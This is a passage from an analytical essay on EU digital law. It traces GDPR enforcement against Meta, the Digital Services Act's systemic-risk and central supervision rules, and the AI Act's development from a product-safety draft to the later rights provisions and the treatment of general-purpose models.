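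The Board agreed with the objectors on 5 December 2022. The EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023) explains that behavioural advertising was not a core element of the services, so Meta had no legal ground for it. The Board also told Ireland to raise its proposed fines, which were capped at €36 million for Facebook and €23 million for Instagram. The final fines were €210 million and €180 million, a total of €390 million and more than six times the proposed maximum.

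The one-stop shop could therefore correct a lenient lead authority, but the correction took four years and seven months and was possible only because Ireland had eventually sent a draft decision. The procedure had no comparable remedy when a lead authority sent no draft.

The Irish authority then took the Board to court. The Board had ordered it to open a new investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data, and the Irish authority argued that the Board had no "general supervision role" over independent national authorities. The General Court dismissed the challenge in January 2025, as McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* reports. Companies can also sue the Board. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held in February 2026 that WhatsApp may challenge a binding decision of the Board directly, and sent the case back to the General Court,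 which had not yet considered the merits. Ireland had opened its investigation of WhatsApp in December 2018.

The ICCL calculated in 2023 that the Board had overruled 75 per cent of Ireland's decisions in EU cross-border cases. Dixon responded, "I'm not sure it is even a statistic", according to the ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023). There were so few decisions that each one changes the percentage a lot, but Meta was not the only case.

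### A repair that applies from 2027

The Commission proposed a separate regulation on GDPR procedure in July 2023, and the EU adopted it in November 2025. It applies to complaints lodged from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the lead authority has three months from confirming its role to send the other authorities a summary of the key issues, and they have four weeks to comment. It must send a draft decision within fifteen months, or twelve in simple cases. It can extend the fifteen-month limit once, by twelve months, in exceptional cases. Under these rules the Irish draft on Meta would have been due within 27 months, but it took about 41. A late decision remains valid, but a court may count the delay against the authority if a complainant sues it for inaction.

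The regulation also addresses the withdrawn complaints. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2025), handling a complaint "shall always lead to a decision" that can be challenged in court. Authorities may still close a complaint early if the company has ended the infringement, but the complainant may object.

The new regulation kept the lead authority. According to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement of the General Data*, the Parliament had wanted the Board to settle disagreements much earlier in an investigation, and had wanted other authorities to be able to formally request an investigation. The compromise relies mainly on deadlines, simplified procedures and a shared electronic file. This is a clear example of layering. Lawmakers added a second regulation to the first without changing the allocation of power,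 which critics had complained about most. By 2025 every authority, and every company with an Irish headquarters, had organised its work around the lead authority.

### How the Digital Services Act works

The EU had meanwhile taken a different approach in platform law. The Digital Services Act updates the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, under which platforms were not liable for illegal content they didn't know about and each answered to the authorities of the country where it was established. *The “Governance Turn” in EU Digital Policy* (Stockreiter, 2025) places the directive in a "hands-off" phase. Its *country-of-origin principle* had brought platforms under Irish supervision long before the GDPR.

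The Digital Services Act has rules for platforms of all sizes, such as a duty to let users report illegal content. Its special duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies publish their user numbers, the Commission designates the services that reach the threshold, and the special duties begin four months later. The first designations, in April 2023, covered seventeen platforms and two search engines, including Facebook, TikTok, Wikipedia and Google Search.

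The number of users is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger. The fashion retailer Zalando qualified for central supervision, while a small forum where people plan attacks does not. Zalando lost a court challenge over how to count its customers.

Article 34 requires each designated company to identify and assess the systemic risks that come from the design of its service, including its algorithms, or from how people use it. The company must do this at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must consider how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising contribute. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, which may include changing the recommendation system, redesigning the interface, checking users' ages and labelling deepfakes.

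Article 37 requires the company to pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year, and to give the auditors access to its data and premises. The auditors' opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the company has a month to say how it will act on the recommendations or justify not following them. It must also publish the risk assessment and the audit, but may leave out confidential material.

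Papakonstantinou and De Hert coined the phrase "GDPR mimesis" for the tendency of later EU digital laws to copy the GDPR. In *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*, they include the Digital Services Act among the laws they examine. The act's risk assessment partly fits their description. Like the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, it has the company assess its own risks and choose the safeguards. But a platform must repeat the assessment every year, pay for an audit and publish the results, none of which the GDPR requires. It must also consider harm to elections or public health, where there may be no identifiable victim and no misuse of personal data.

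The important words for AI in the Digital Services Act are "algorithmic systems". In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that it and the Digital Markets Act, its companion on competition, might change how large technology companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would.

### Who supervises the largest platforms, and why

Article 56 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the special duties. The Commission shares supervision of the largest platforms under the general rules with the national regulator of the country where the platform has its main establishment, while national regulators alone supervise smaller platforms. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It also charges the designated companies a yearly fee to cover their supervision, so this work doesn't depend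 on funding from a national finance ministry.

The Commission's December 2020 draft of the Digital Services Act kept national regulators in charge of even the largest platforms, but let the Commission take over if a regulator failed to act or asked it to. In the 2021 Council negotiations, France wanted regulators in the countries where users live to have power over platforms based elsewhere. Ireland and other countries with open digital economies defended the country-of-origin principle, under which the country where a platform is based regulates it. The ministers' agreement of 25 November 2021 kept that principle for most services and gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce the special duties of the largest platforms.

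The timing fits the theory that GDPR experience caused the move to central supervision. The ICCL published its count in September 2021, the same month that Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million after the Board rejected Ireland's proposal of €30 to €50 million. Schrems's organisation published the lenient Meta draft in October. Politicians and campaigners who wanted central enforcement often cited Dublin as a warning. However, some of the most familiar evidence came too late. On 6 December 2021, according to Hunton, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to take action over Ireland's enforcement. The Board's decision on Meta came a year after that, when the Digital Services Act was already law.

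Central supervision had other motives besides the Irish backlog. France had been unhappy with the country-of-origin principle since before the GDPR. The Commission had already given itself a large role in its draft, and on the same day it proposed making itself the main enforcer of the Digital Markets Act, following its long practice in competition law. The bargain also suited both camps, because France got a supervisor outside Dublin and Ireland avoided having two dozen foreign regulators pursue companies based there. The recitals justify central supervision by the number of people a large platform can harm and the difficulty of detecting its failures, and mention neither the bargain nor the GDPR's record. Most likely, some central power would have emerged anyway, and the Irish backlog helped make it exclusive.

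The contrast with 2012 is better evidence of path dependence. The Commission tried then to gain power over national data protection decisions, but failed because independent authorities already existed and defended their position. In 2021 most countries had no platform regulator with a comparable position to defend, and many had not decided which body would do the job. The Charter requires an independent authority for personal data but not for content moderation. Central supervision was also more practical for platforms, since one office can supervise about twenty services but could never supervise every employer with a payroll.

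Central supervision exposes enforcement to political pressure, which the data protection model was designed to avoid. The Commission is a political executive that also negotiates trade, and it now judges how platforms handle public debate. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. An independent regulator could also come under such pressure, but the Commission is more exposed because it has other interests to bargain over.

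### What counts as a systemic risk

Financial regulators use "systemic risk" for the danger that one bank's failure spreads to others. The Digital Services Act borrowed the term without defining it. Article 34 lists four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and negative effects concerning gender-based violence, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. The act sets no threshold for how many people must suffer before a harm becomes systemic, and no method for measuring damage to civic discourse.

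Some critics fear that a platform facing a vague duty and a 6 per cent fine will remove lawful speech to be safe. Others expect companies to define their risks so that existing safeguards look sufficient. Stockreiter, who interviewed sixteen officials, experts and civil society representatives, takes the second view. She argues that tools from internal market law cannot deal properly with ethical and social harm, and that they leave companies "significant room for manoeuvre".

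The loose wording of Article 34 can be defended because it covers new recommendation systems without amendment, while a list of banned designs would soon be out of date. Perhaps for the same reason, the AI Act later borrowed the term "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The drafters of the Digital Services Act didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can itself be a platform or search engine.

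### The first audits and decisions

Companies wrote their first assessments in 2023 but published them only in late 2024, with the first audits. Auditors passed the platforms on many individual duties and failed them on others. They had most difficulty with Articles 34 and 35, because there is no agreed standard for when an assessment is diligent or a safeguard reasonable, and they often used benchmarks the platform had written. Some gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating. Civil society groups complained that the assessments described existing safeguards at length but gave little data on whether they worked.

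The Commission's early cases are more encouraging about Article 34. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with points for watching videos, because TikTok had launched the rewards in France and Spain without first assessing the risk of addiction. After the Commission threatened to suspend the programme, TikTok withdrew it and promised not to bring it back. The Commission made that promise legally binding in August, 105 days after opening the case. The breach was simple to establish because the Commission only had to check whether TikTok had done the assessment before launch.

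Judging the quality of an assessment takes longer. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the online marketplace Temu had based its assessment on general industry information instead of examining the illegal products on its own site. This suggests that even a vague duty sets a minimum standard, at least where a regulator can check by buying the goods.

The Commission issued the first fine under the act, €120 million, against X in December 2025, two years after opening proceedings. The Meta case under the GDPR had taken more than twice as long. But the decision against X covered only misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The Commission postponed a decision on how X assessed and limited the spread of illegal content, which it had also been investigating.

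## 2018 to April 2021: the Commission drafts AI rules as product safety law

When the European Commission published its first strategy for artificial intelligence in April 2018, it did not plan a new law. The GDPR would apply a month later. According to Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, EU policymakers expected the GDPR to guard against the dangers of AI, and they could hardly call it outdated before anyone had used it. Companies were also warning that legislation would leave Europe further behind the United States and China. Data protection law therefore initially delayed AI regulation in Europe.

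### From ethics guidelines to the White Paper

The Commission instead appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write voluntary guidelines. Smuha estimates that about half of them came from industry, while Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius put the share at two thirds in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The guidelines, published in April 2019, set seven requirements for developers: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

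Two months later the group went further and recommended legal safeguards based on risk, with precaution where the threat was unacceptable or substantial. It wanted public bodies to be required to follow the guidelines. It also asked the Commission to consider requiring private companies to assess their effect on fundamental rights, consult the people concerned, accept audits and provide effective redress. But members complained that industry pressure had led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". Within weeks Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become President of the Commission, promised legislation on AI in her first 100 days.

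In that time she delivered a White Paper, a document in which the Commission sets out plans and invites comments. It appeared in February 2020 and proposed new duties, taken from the guidelines, only for high-risk AI applications. An application was high-risk if significant risks were likely both in its sector, such as health care or transport, and in its particular use. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, counted as high-risk in any sector. Developers would have to put high-risk applications through a conformity assessment before selling them, as makers of toys and medical devices do with their products.

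The Commission acknowledged in the White Paper that EU product safety rules applied to products but not services, and dealt mainly with risks present when a product first went on sale, even though an update can later change what software does. It proposed adjusting and extending the rules.

The choice of product safety law as the model probably affected which of the group's ideas survived. Data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, which a manufacturer can build and document, all became proposed duties, but social and environmental well-being did not. Smuha adds that the Commission largely overlooked the group's concern for democracy and the rule of law and ignored its advice on unacceptable harm.

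A leaked version of the White Paper had also contained a moratorium on facial recognition, which the Commission removed before publication. Governments that wanted the technology for their police are a likelier cause than the choice of product law, which allows bans.

### The options in the impact assessment

The Commission has to publish an impact assessment with any major proposal, comparing the options it considered. For AI there were five:

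1. A voluntary EU label for AI systems. Companies with the riskiest products could simply decline to apply for it.
2. Separate rules for each sector as problems arose. These might have worked well in some sectors, but they would have left gaps and inconsistencies between them.
3. One law with binding requirements for high-risk AI systems only.
4. The same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for everyone else. The Commission chose this option, which it labelled "3+".
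5. One law with binding requirements for all AI systems. The Commission thought this would burden developers of harmless software for little gain.

The Commission estimated in its impact assessment that by 2025 compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Its internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the first version of the assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and accepted a revised version in March 2021.

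The options differ in how many systems they cover and whether compliance is compulsory, but all of them place requirements on the companies that build or supply AI. None centres on claims that an affected person could bring. The Parliament had asked for something closer to that in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution with a complete draft regulation on the ethics of AI, which included a right to redress for people harmed by a high-risk system. Shortly before the Commission's proposal, Papakonstantinou and De Hert wrote in the European Law Blog's *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis* that this draft closely resembled the GDPR. It had a list of principles, risk assessments, a European certificate and national supervisory authorities.

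So the Commission had access to a more GDPR-like design six months before it published its own. It did not need to reject that design explicitly, because it had never listed the design as an option.

Economic aims explain part of the difference. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the April 2021 proposal begins with AI's benefits to society and the advantages it could give European companies. Kaminski and Selbst argue that risk regulation suited these aims because it usually takes a technology's adoption for granted and focuses on fixing its faults.

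### What Articles 114 and 16 allowed

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. It is well suited to rules on what companies may sell, since a seller who meets one set of requirements can trade in every member state. It is much less suited to rules on how the police use their own cameras. The article also excludes measures on employees' rights and interests, so the EU could use it to regulate a hiring tool as a product but not to write labour law.

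The GDPR rests on Article 16, which gives the EU power to protect people when companies and public bodies process their personal data. The European Commission's *Regulation on a European Approach for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a draft leaked before publication, cites only Article 114. The published text, the European Commission's *European Union Draft Artificial Intelligence Act*, cites both. The Commission needed Article 16 for one part of the proposal, the restrictions on police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places. Smuha doubts that the two articles together can support rules on AI in the public sector, and thinks opponents could therefore challenge parts of the law in court.

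The treaties made a market law the easy choice for the Commission, but Article 114 did not prevent that law from giving rights to the people affected. The 1995 data protection directive rested on the same power and gave people rights. So did the draft Digital Services Act, which let users contest the removal of their posts. Parliament later added remedies to the AI Act without changing its two legal bases.

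Under Article 114, member states also can't set stricter rules of their own where the EU has fully harmonised an area, with narrow exceptions that need the Commission's approval. The draft defined AI broadly enough to cover a great deal of ordinary software, but it placed heavy duties only on high-risk systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that it would have stopped member states from restricting the sale of any AI system, including the many for which it set no requirements. They consider this unusual even for product law, which normally leaves member states free to regulate where it sets no requirements. The draft's effect on national rules about *using* AI was less clear.

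### Which law did the drafters copy?

The proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by risk. It prohibited a few practices, including some kinds of manipulation and social scoring by public authorities. It required disclosure for a few kinds of system, such as chatbots and deepfakes. Most of the text dealt with two kinds of high-risk system. The first were products, or safety components of products, that already needed an outside check under EU law, such as certain medical devices and machines. The second were systems with listed uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, policing, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. The Commission could add uses within these areas but not new areas.

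Scholars disagree about where this design came from. Papakonstantinou and De Hert see "GDPR mimesis" in the draft AI Act. Their test is fairly strict, since a law imitates the GDPR only if its definitions, duties and institutions all resemble the GDPR's. They find that the draft meets it. Kaminski and Selbst think the Act may have started as a "transplant" of product safety law. They say it treats AI systems like lifts or toys, though many are bureaucratic procedures for making decisions about people.

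Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, take a position between these two. They describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, which could fail if lawmakers overlook the structural differences between the two traditions. An earlier version (2022) called it a "medley". They explain the design's problems through institutional path dependence, the difficulty of keeping pace with technology, and how regulators view technology.

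One can test these claims by checking whether EU product law contained each supposedly borrowed feature before the GDPR existed. The best place to look is Decision 768/2008, a set of model articles that the EU adopted in 2008 so that its laws on toys, lifts and other goods would share definitions and procedures. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius find that much of the draft's wording comes from this decision. Medical device law, which dates from the 1990s, supplies most of what the decision lacks.

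| Concept in the April 2021 draft | Product law before the GDPR | Data protection law | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Medical device law, 1993, in similar words | Purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of data | Product law |
| Placing on the market | 2008 decision, almost identical definition | No equivalent | Product law |
| Conformity assessment | 2008 decision, including self-assessment | Impact assessment, without a certificate | Product law |
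| Accountability | 2008 decision: makers must demonstrate conformity on request | General principle in the GDPR | Product law |
| Registration | Medical device law, 1990s | Registers under the 1995 directive, which the GDPR ended | Probably product law |
| EU representatives | Optional in 2008 decision, compulsory for medical devices | Compulsory since 1995 | Either |
| National authorities with a European board | National authorities, with only working groups between them | Both | Authorities from product law, board from the GDPR |
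| Turnover fines | Left to member states | Up to 2 or 4 per cent in the GDPR | GDPR |

The claim about definitions is the weakest. Papakonstantinou and De Hert liken the draft's providers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives to the actors defined in the GDPR. But the last three all appear in the 2008 decision, and the draft's "provider" matches the decision's "manufacturer", which also includes someone who has a product made and sells it under their own name or trademark. They also compare the draft's "users" to the GDPR's data subjects, the people whom the data are about. But under the draft, the user of a hiring tool is the employer, whose nearest counterpart in the GDPR is the controller.

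They anticipate the objection from product law and answer it in a footnote listing three features that they say product law lacks. One is the principle of accountability. But the articles they cite for it, which require providers and importers to give authorities the documents that demonstrate conformity, follow the 2008 decision almost word for word. Another is the requirement that authorities be impartial and objective. A regulation that accompanied the 2008 decision already required market surveillance authorities to work impartially, and the decision itself required the authorities that approve certifiers to be objective and impartial. The draft's rule on national authorities did not include the GDPR's phrase "complete independence".

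The third feature, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, is a better example. Like the European Data Protection Board, it was to consist of the heads of national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Unlike the data protection board, it would have the Commission as its chair and could advise but not settle disputes. The draft therefore fails Papakonstantinou and De Hert's own test, which requires all three kinds of resemblance.

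The fines are the clearest borrowing from the GDPR. The leaked draft had a maximum of 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, while the published proposal had three tiers. The top tier, for prohibited practices and poor data quality, was €30 million or 6 per cent, the same percentage as in the draft Digital Services Act. The other two, €20 million or 4 per cent and €10 million or 2 per cent, match the GDPR's two ceilings.

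The leaked draft also had a human oversight provision that resembled guidance from data protection regulators. Organisations using high-risk systems would have had to ensure that staff could disregard a system's output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The published proposal instead let these organisations decide how to organise oversight, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call a reversal. As a result, a provider with little fear of regulators could write undemanding instructions, and an employer who followed them would not be in breach.

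Almada and Petit's description fits this evidence best. The tools come mostly from product law, and the aim of protecting fundamental rights comes from elsewhere. Path dependence probably helped produce this combination for some kinds of system, but it isn't needed to explain others. A lift with AI in its brakes already had to pass a conformity assessment, so the practical sense of adding AI requirements to that procedure is enough to explain the choice. A hiring tool had no such history, and there the existing arrangements probably did make a difference. The Commission had model articles to copy, national authorities that knew the procedure, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to fill in the details.

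The rules on outside checks support this reading. Under product law, some manufacturers need approval from a notified body, a certification firm accredited by a national authority. AI in a medical device would still need this approval wherever the device did. But providers could assess almost all the systems on the list of eight areas themselves. The Commission explained that expertise in auditing such systems was only beginning to develop. The only exception was remote biometric identification, and even there providers could assess their own systems if they followed official standards, once these existed. The strictness of the check therefore depended far more on which certifiers already existed than on how much harm a system could do.

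A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so most providers would follow the standard and never interpret the law themselves. This works tolerably for products such as trampolines, but under the draft the private standards bodies CEN and CENELEC would also have had to decide when training data is sufficiently representative for a system that sorts job applicants or benefit claims. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that this could put a "constitutional bomb" under the whole product safety framework, because courts may object when private bodies in effect write rules on fundamental rights.

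### The person missing from the draft

In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a joint opinion on the proposal. They wrote that the absence of any reference to the individual affected by an AI system "appears as a blind spot in the Proposal" (quoted in Kaminski and Selbst). They also called for a general ban on AI that automatically recognises human features in public places.

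These regulators had an interest in the matter, since they also wanted data protection authorities to supervise the new law. But the draft's text supports their point. It gave duties to providers, importers, distributors and users, and powers to authorities. It gave people whom a system had rejected, scored or misidentified no right to demand an explanation, file a complaint or sue. They could not see the technical documentation either, because providers had to show it only to regulators and certifiers.

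The best defence of the draft is that other laws already gave people these rights. Kaminski and Selbst accept that this partly justifies the product safety approach. The GDPR lets individuals complain and sue, EU law prohibits discrimination in employment, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights applies throughout. A second set of rights might only have caused confusion.

The defence has limits. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, and most employers can say that a person made the final decision. Discrimination law requires evidence, which applicants struggle to get when the documentation is confidential. Kaminski and Selbst add that the EU's Court of Justice has been able to protect people's rights under the GDPR because individuals bring cases that national courts refer to it. With no comparable right to sue, fewer cases about the AI Act would reach the Court.

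Data protection law therefore influenced the draft most through what the Commission felt it could leave out. The GDPR had been a reason not to legislate on AI at all in 2018, but by 2021 it was a reason to legislate without individual rights. This is layering, because the Commission added a product safety law on top of the GDPR and expected the GDPR to cover whatever the new law omitted.

### A CV-screening tool under the April 2021 draft

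Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that ranks job applications. The software counts as an AI system if it uses one of the techniques the draft lists, which include machine learning and statistical methods. The company states in its brochure and instructions that the software is for screening job candidates. This statement determines the software's *intended purpose*, and the draft's high-risk list includes screening applications under employment.

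The company must then set up a risk management system, check that its training data are relevant and representative, keep technical documentation, and design the software to log events and allow human oversight. The draft would let it process data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR restricts, where strictly necessary to detect bias. The company assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and enters the system in a public EU database. It can then sell the software in every member state. If the software later turns out to be dangerous, a market surveillance authority can order the company to correct or withdraw it.

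The employer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls. It must also use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires, which is one of the few places where the draft directly connects the two laws. Earlier product safety laws did not impose duties on users after installation, so this part of the draft draws partly on a different tradition.

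The design works reasonably well for this tool, except that it leaves out the applicant. One company builds the tool, another uses it, and both know what it is for. Kaminski and Selbst identify this arrangement as the mental model behind the whole Act.

### A general-purpose text model under the same draft

GPT-3, a language model by OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters. It continues whatever text someone gives it, so it can write an advertisement, summarise a contract or rank CVs. OpenAI began offering it to other companies through an online interface in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal.

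It would have counted as an AI system, because the draft's definition included software that generates content. OpenAI's location would not have mattered, because the draft covered anyone placing AI systems on the EU market. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) sets out this scope clause for governments to comment on.

Every entry on the high-risk list described systems intended for some use, and the intended purpose was whatever the provider specified in its instructions, sales materials and documentation. OpenAI could truthfully have specified that GPT-3 generates text, which is not on the list, so the main duties would not have applied to it. The draft required providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only for systems that were already high-risk.

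An employer might then instruct GPT-3 to rank job applications. The draft treated anyone who put a high-risk system into service under their own name as its provider, with all of a provider's duties. It is unclear whether writing a prompt would have been enough to make the employer a provider. If so, it would have had to document the training data and test the accuracy of a model it had not built and could not inspect, and OpenAI would have had no duty to help. This reverses the logic of product law. The 2008 decision gives conformity assessment to the manufacturer because the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail.

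Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed the same problem in the chatbot rule, which required providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine. They asked whether GPT-3 would have to end every tweet with "#bot". They also noted that a vendor could avoid the ban on manipulative systems by selling a general-purpose system that its customers could reconfigure.

Timing alone does not explain this gap, because the Commission's drafters knew that companies built AI systems on models from other suppliers. The draft required providers to record any pre-trained systems they had used, and a recital encouraged the suppliers of such models to cooperate with them. It treated a pre-trained model as a component, like a motor that a lift maker buys, and made the company selling the finished product responsible for it. This makes sense for motors, which do much the same thing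 in every lift, but much less sense for a model that customers use for unrelated tasks.

The Commission's drafters classified AI systems by purpose, as medical device law does, because they wanted to confine the heavy duties to a few systems. Product law did not require this. The EU's General Product Safety Directive of 2001 covers consumer goods that have no specific safety law, and it judges a product by its normal or reasonably foreseeable use, so it covers a kitchen knife even though the knife has many uses.

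The effect was greatest for the dangers posed by the most capable models. No provider would list helping to design a pathogen or break into a computer network as an intended purpose. The Commission also could not have added such uses to the high-risk list on its own, because none of the list's eight areas covered them.

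## April 2021 to June 2024: Parliament and Council add individual rights and general-purpose models

The Commission's draft gave no rights to the people whom AI systems assess, and its rules did not fit models without a particular purpose. Parliament and the Council worked on both problems for the next three years. They could take wording for individual rights from the GDPR, but they had much less to copy for general-purpose models. They changed course several times on those models before settling on a design that resembles platform law.

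Parliament started work on the AI Act with far more experience of data protection than the Council's negotiators had. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees led its work jointly, while the Council gave the proposal to its telecommunications working party. The civil liberties committee had also led Parliament's work on the GDPR, which justice ministers had negotiated for the Council.

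Palmiotto (2025), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, uses process tracing to find out what raised or lowered the protection of fundamental rights during the negotiations. This method reconstructs the steps of a decision to see what caused the outcome. Palmiotto reports that the EU institutions held broadly different views of how AI threatens rights and which legal framework should deal with it. The three rights provisions in the final Act support this finding, because Parliament took them largely from the GDPR and the negotiators then cut them back.

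### An impact assessment that most companies can skip

Soon after the Commission published its proposal, more than 120 human rights and civil society groups raised concerns about it, as Pop recounts in *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI*. One of their main requests was that organisations assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it. The Council's position of December 2022 did not include this requirement, but Parliament's position of June 2023 added it in a new Article 29a.

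Parliament modelled its impact assessment on the GDPR's data protection impact assessment but asked for more. A *deployer* (Parliament's new word for an organisation that uses an AI system) would have had to assess any listed high-risk system before using it, except in critical infrastructure. The assessment would have described the people affected and the likely harm to their rights, with a detailed plan to reduce that harm. A deployer that could not produce such a plan would have had to refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the national authority. Larger deployers would also have had to involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible, and give them six weeks to respond.

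Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain* welcomed the committees' text as a victory for fundamental rights. Article 29a then lost most of its force in the trilogues. Article 27 of the final text, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, what harm it may cause and to whom, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The final text drops the duty to refrain from use and moves the involvement of affected people to a recital.

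In the earlier example of CV-screening software, Parliament's text would have required a private employer to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires one from a city council that hires staff with the same software, but not from a private employer. Both will usually still have to carry out the GDPR's data protection impact assessment.

The cost to business explains the cut in Article 27's coverage better than overlap with the GDPR does. Article 27 lets the new assessment build on the GDPR's, and lawmakers could reasonably ask why an employer should write two similar documents. But public bodies also have to carry out the GDPR's assessment, and Article 27 still covers them. The cut fell almost entirely on private companies. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls the whole law a "realpolitik compromise" between protecting rights and gaining the expected benefits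 of AI.

The final article improves on the GDPR in one respect, because deployers must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which the GDPR does not normally require. They usually do this by filling in a template from the AI Office. However, the Act's list of fines covers deployers' general duties but omits Article 27, so any penalty depends on national law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, has deferred the dates for the rules on high-risk systems.

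### The Council's version of the right to complain

Under the GDPR, a person can complain to an authority, which must investigate as far as appropriate and tell her the outcome, and she can sue the authority if it ignores her for three months. Parliament copied both rights into the AI Act almost word for word, in Articles 68a and 68b.

The final Article 85 instead follows the Council's 2022 position, which let any person or company complain to a market surveillance authority that would handle the complaint under its own procedures. Article 85 adds that the authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance. The authority need not tell complainants what it has decided, and the Act gives them no right to take it to court, although national administrative law may give them one.

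| | GDPR | Parliament, June 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risks before use | Any controller planning high-risk processing | Almost every deployer of a listed high-risk system | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
| What a complaint leads to | An investigation and a report to the complainant | A report to the complainant | The authority takes it into account |
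| Right to sue the authority | Yes | Yes | None in the Act |
| Which decisions require an explanation | Solely automated ones | Those based on a high-risk system's output | Those based on a listed high-risk system's output |

This is a strong case of path dependence. The alternative was available, since Parliament had formally adopted it, but it would have required more change. The Commission's draft had given enforcement to market surveillance authorities, which EU law already required to have procedures for following up complaints. These authorities use complaints as tips about dangerous products, and they would have had to learn to treat each one as a case with two parties, as data protection authorities do.

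Governments may also have feared a flood of complaints like the one in Dublin, a separate motive that would also come from experience with an earlier law. The Act's official justification is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies, much as the Commission had argued in 2021.

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, a campaign group or rival company can complain without being affected, whereas a GDPR complaint must come from the person whose data are at issue or someone acting for her. The Act also extends the EU's directive on collective actions to its own rules, so approved consumer organisations can sue companies whose breaches harm consumers. Amnesty International had campaigned with other groups for three years, but its *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) was highly critical of the outcome.

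### Explanations for partly automated decisions

Parliament had more success with the right to an explanation. It had failed to extend Article 22 of the GDPR beyond solely automated decisions. In the AI Act it avoided that limit through Article 86, which applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure. As under the GDPR, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. She must also consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

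A rejected job applicant can ask the employer for an explanation even if a manager made the final choice, as long as the manager relied on the software's ranking. She is entitled to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Parliament had also wanted deployers to disclose the related input data, which would have let her spot a mistake in her file. Dropping this requirement matters less than it appears to, because she can usually get these data through the GDPR's right of access.

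Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria that the GDPR provides one for fully automated decisions, so the new article mainly matters for partly automated ones. Parliament left the GDPR's Article 22 unchanged and added the new right on top of it. This layering closed a gap that had existed since the French law of 1978. The Act's list of fines does not cover deployers who fail to comply with Article 86 or Article 27.

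These provisions do little about the dangers of the most capable models because they apply only to systems on the high-risk list. Article 86 also requires a decision about a particular person.

### Systems without a purpose

The presidency of the Council rotates among member states every six months, and the country that holds it drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia produced the first one on AI in November 2021. That text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), adds a sentence to the definition of intended purpose stating that general-purpose AI systems do not have one. Under a new Article 52a, selling or using such a system would not by itself bring it within the law. Anyone who used it for a purpose the law covered, or built it into a system that had such a purpose, would become the provider.

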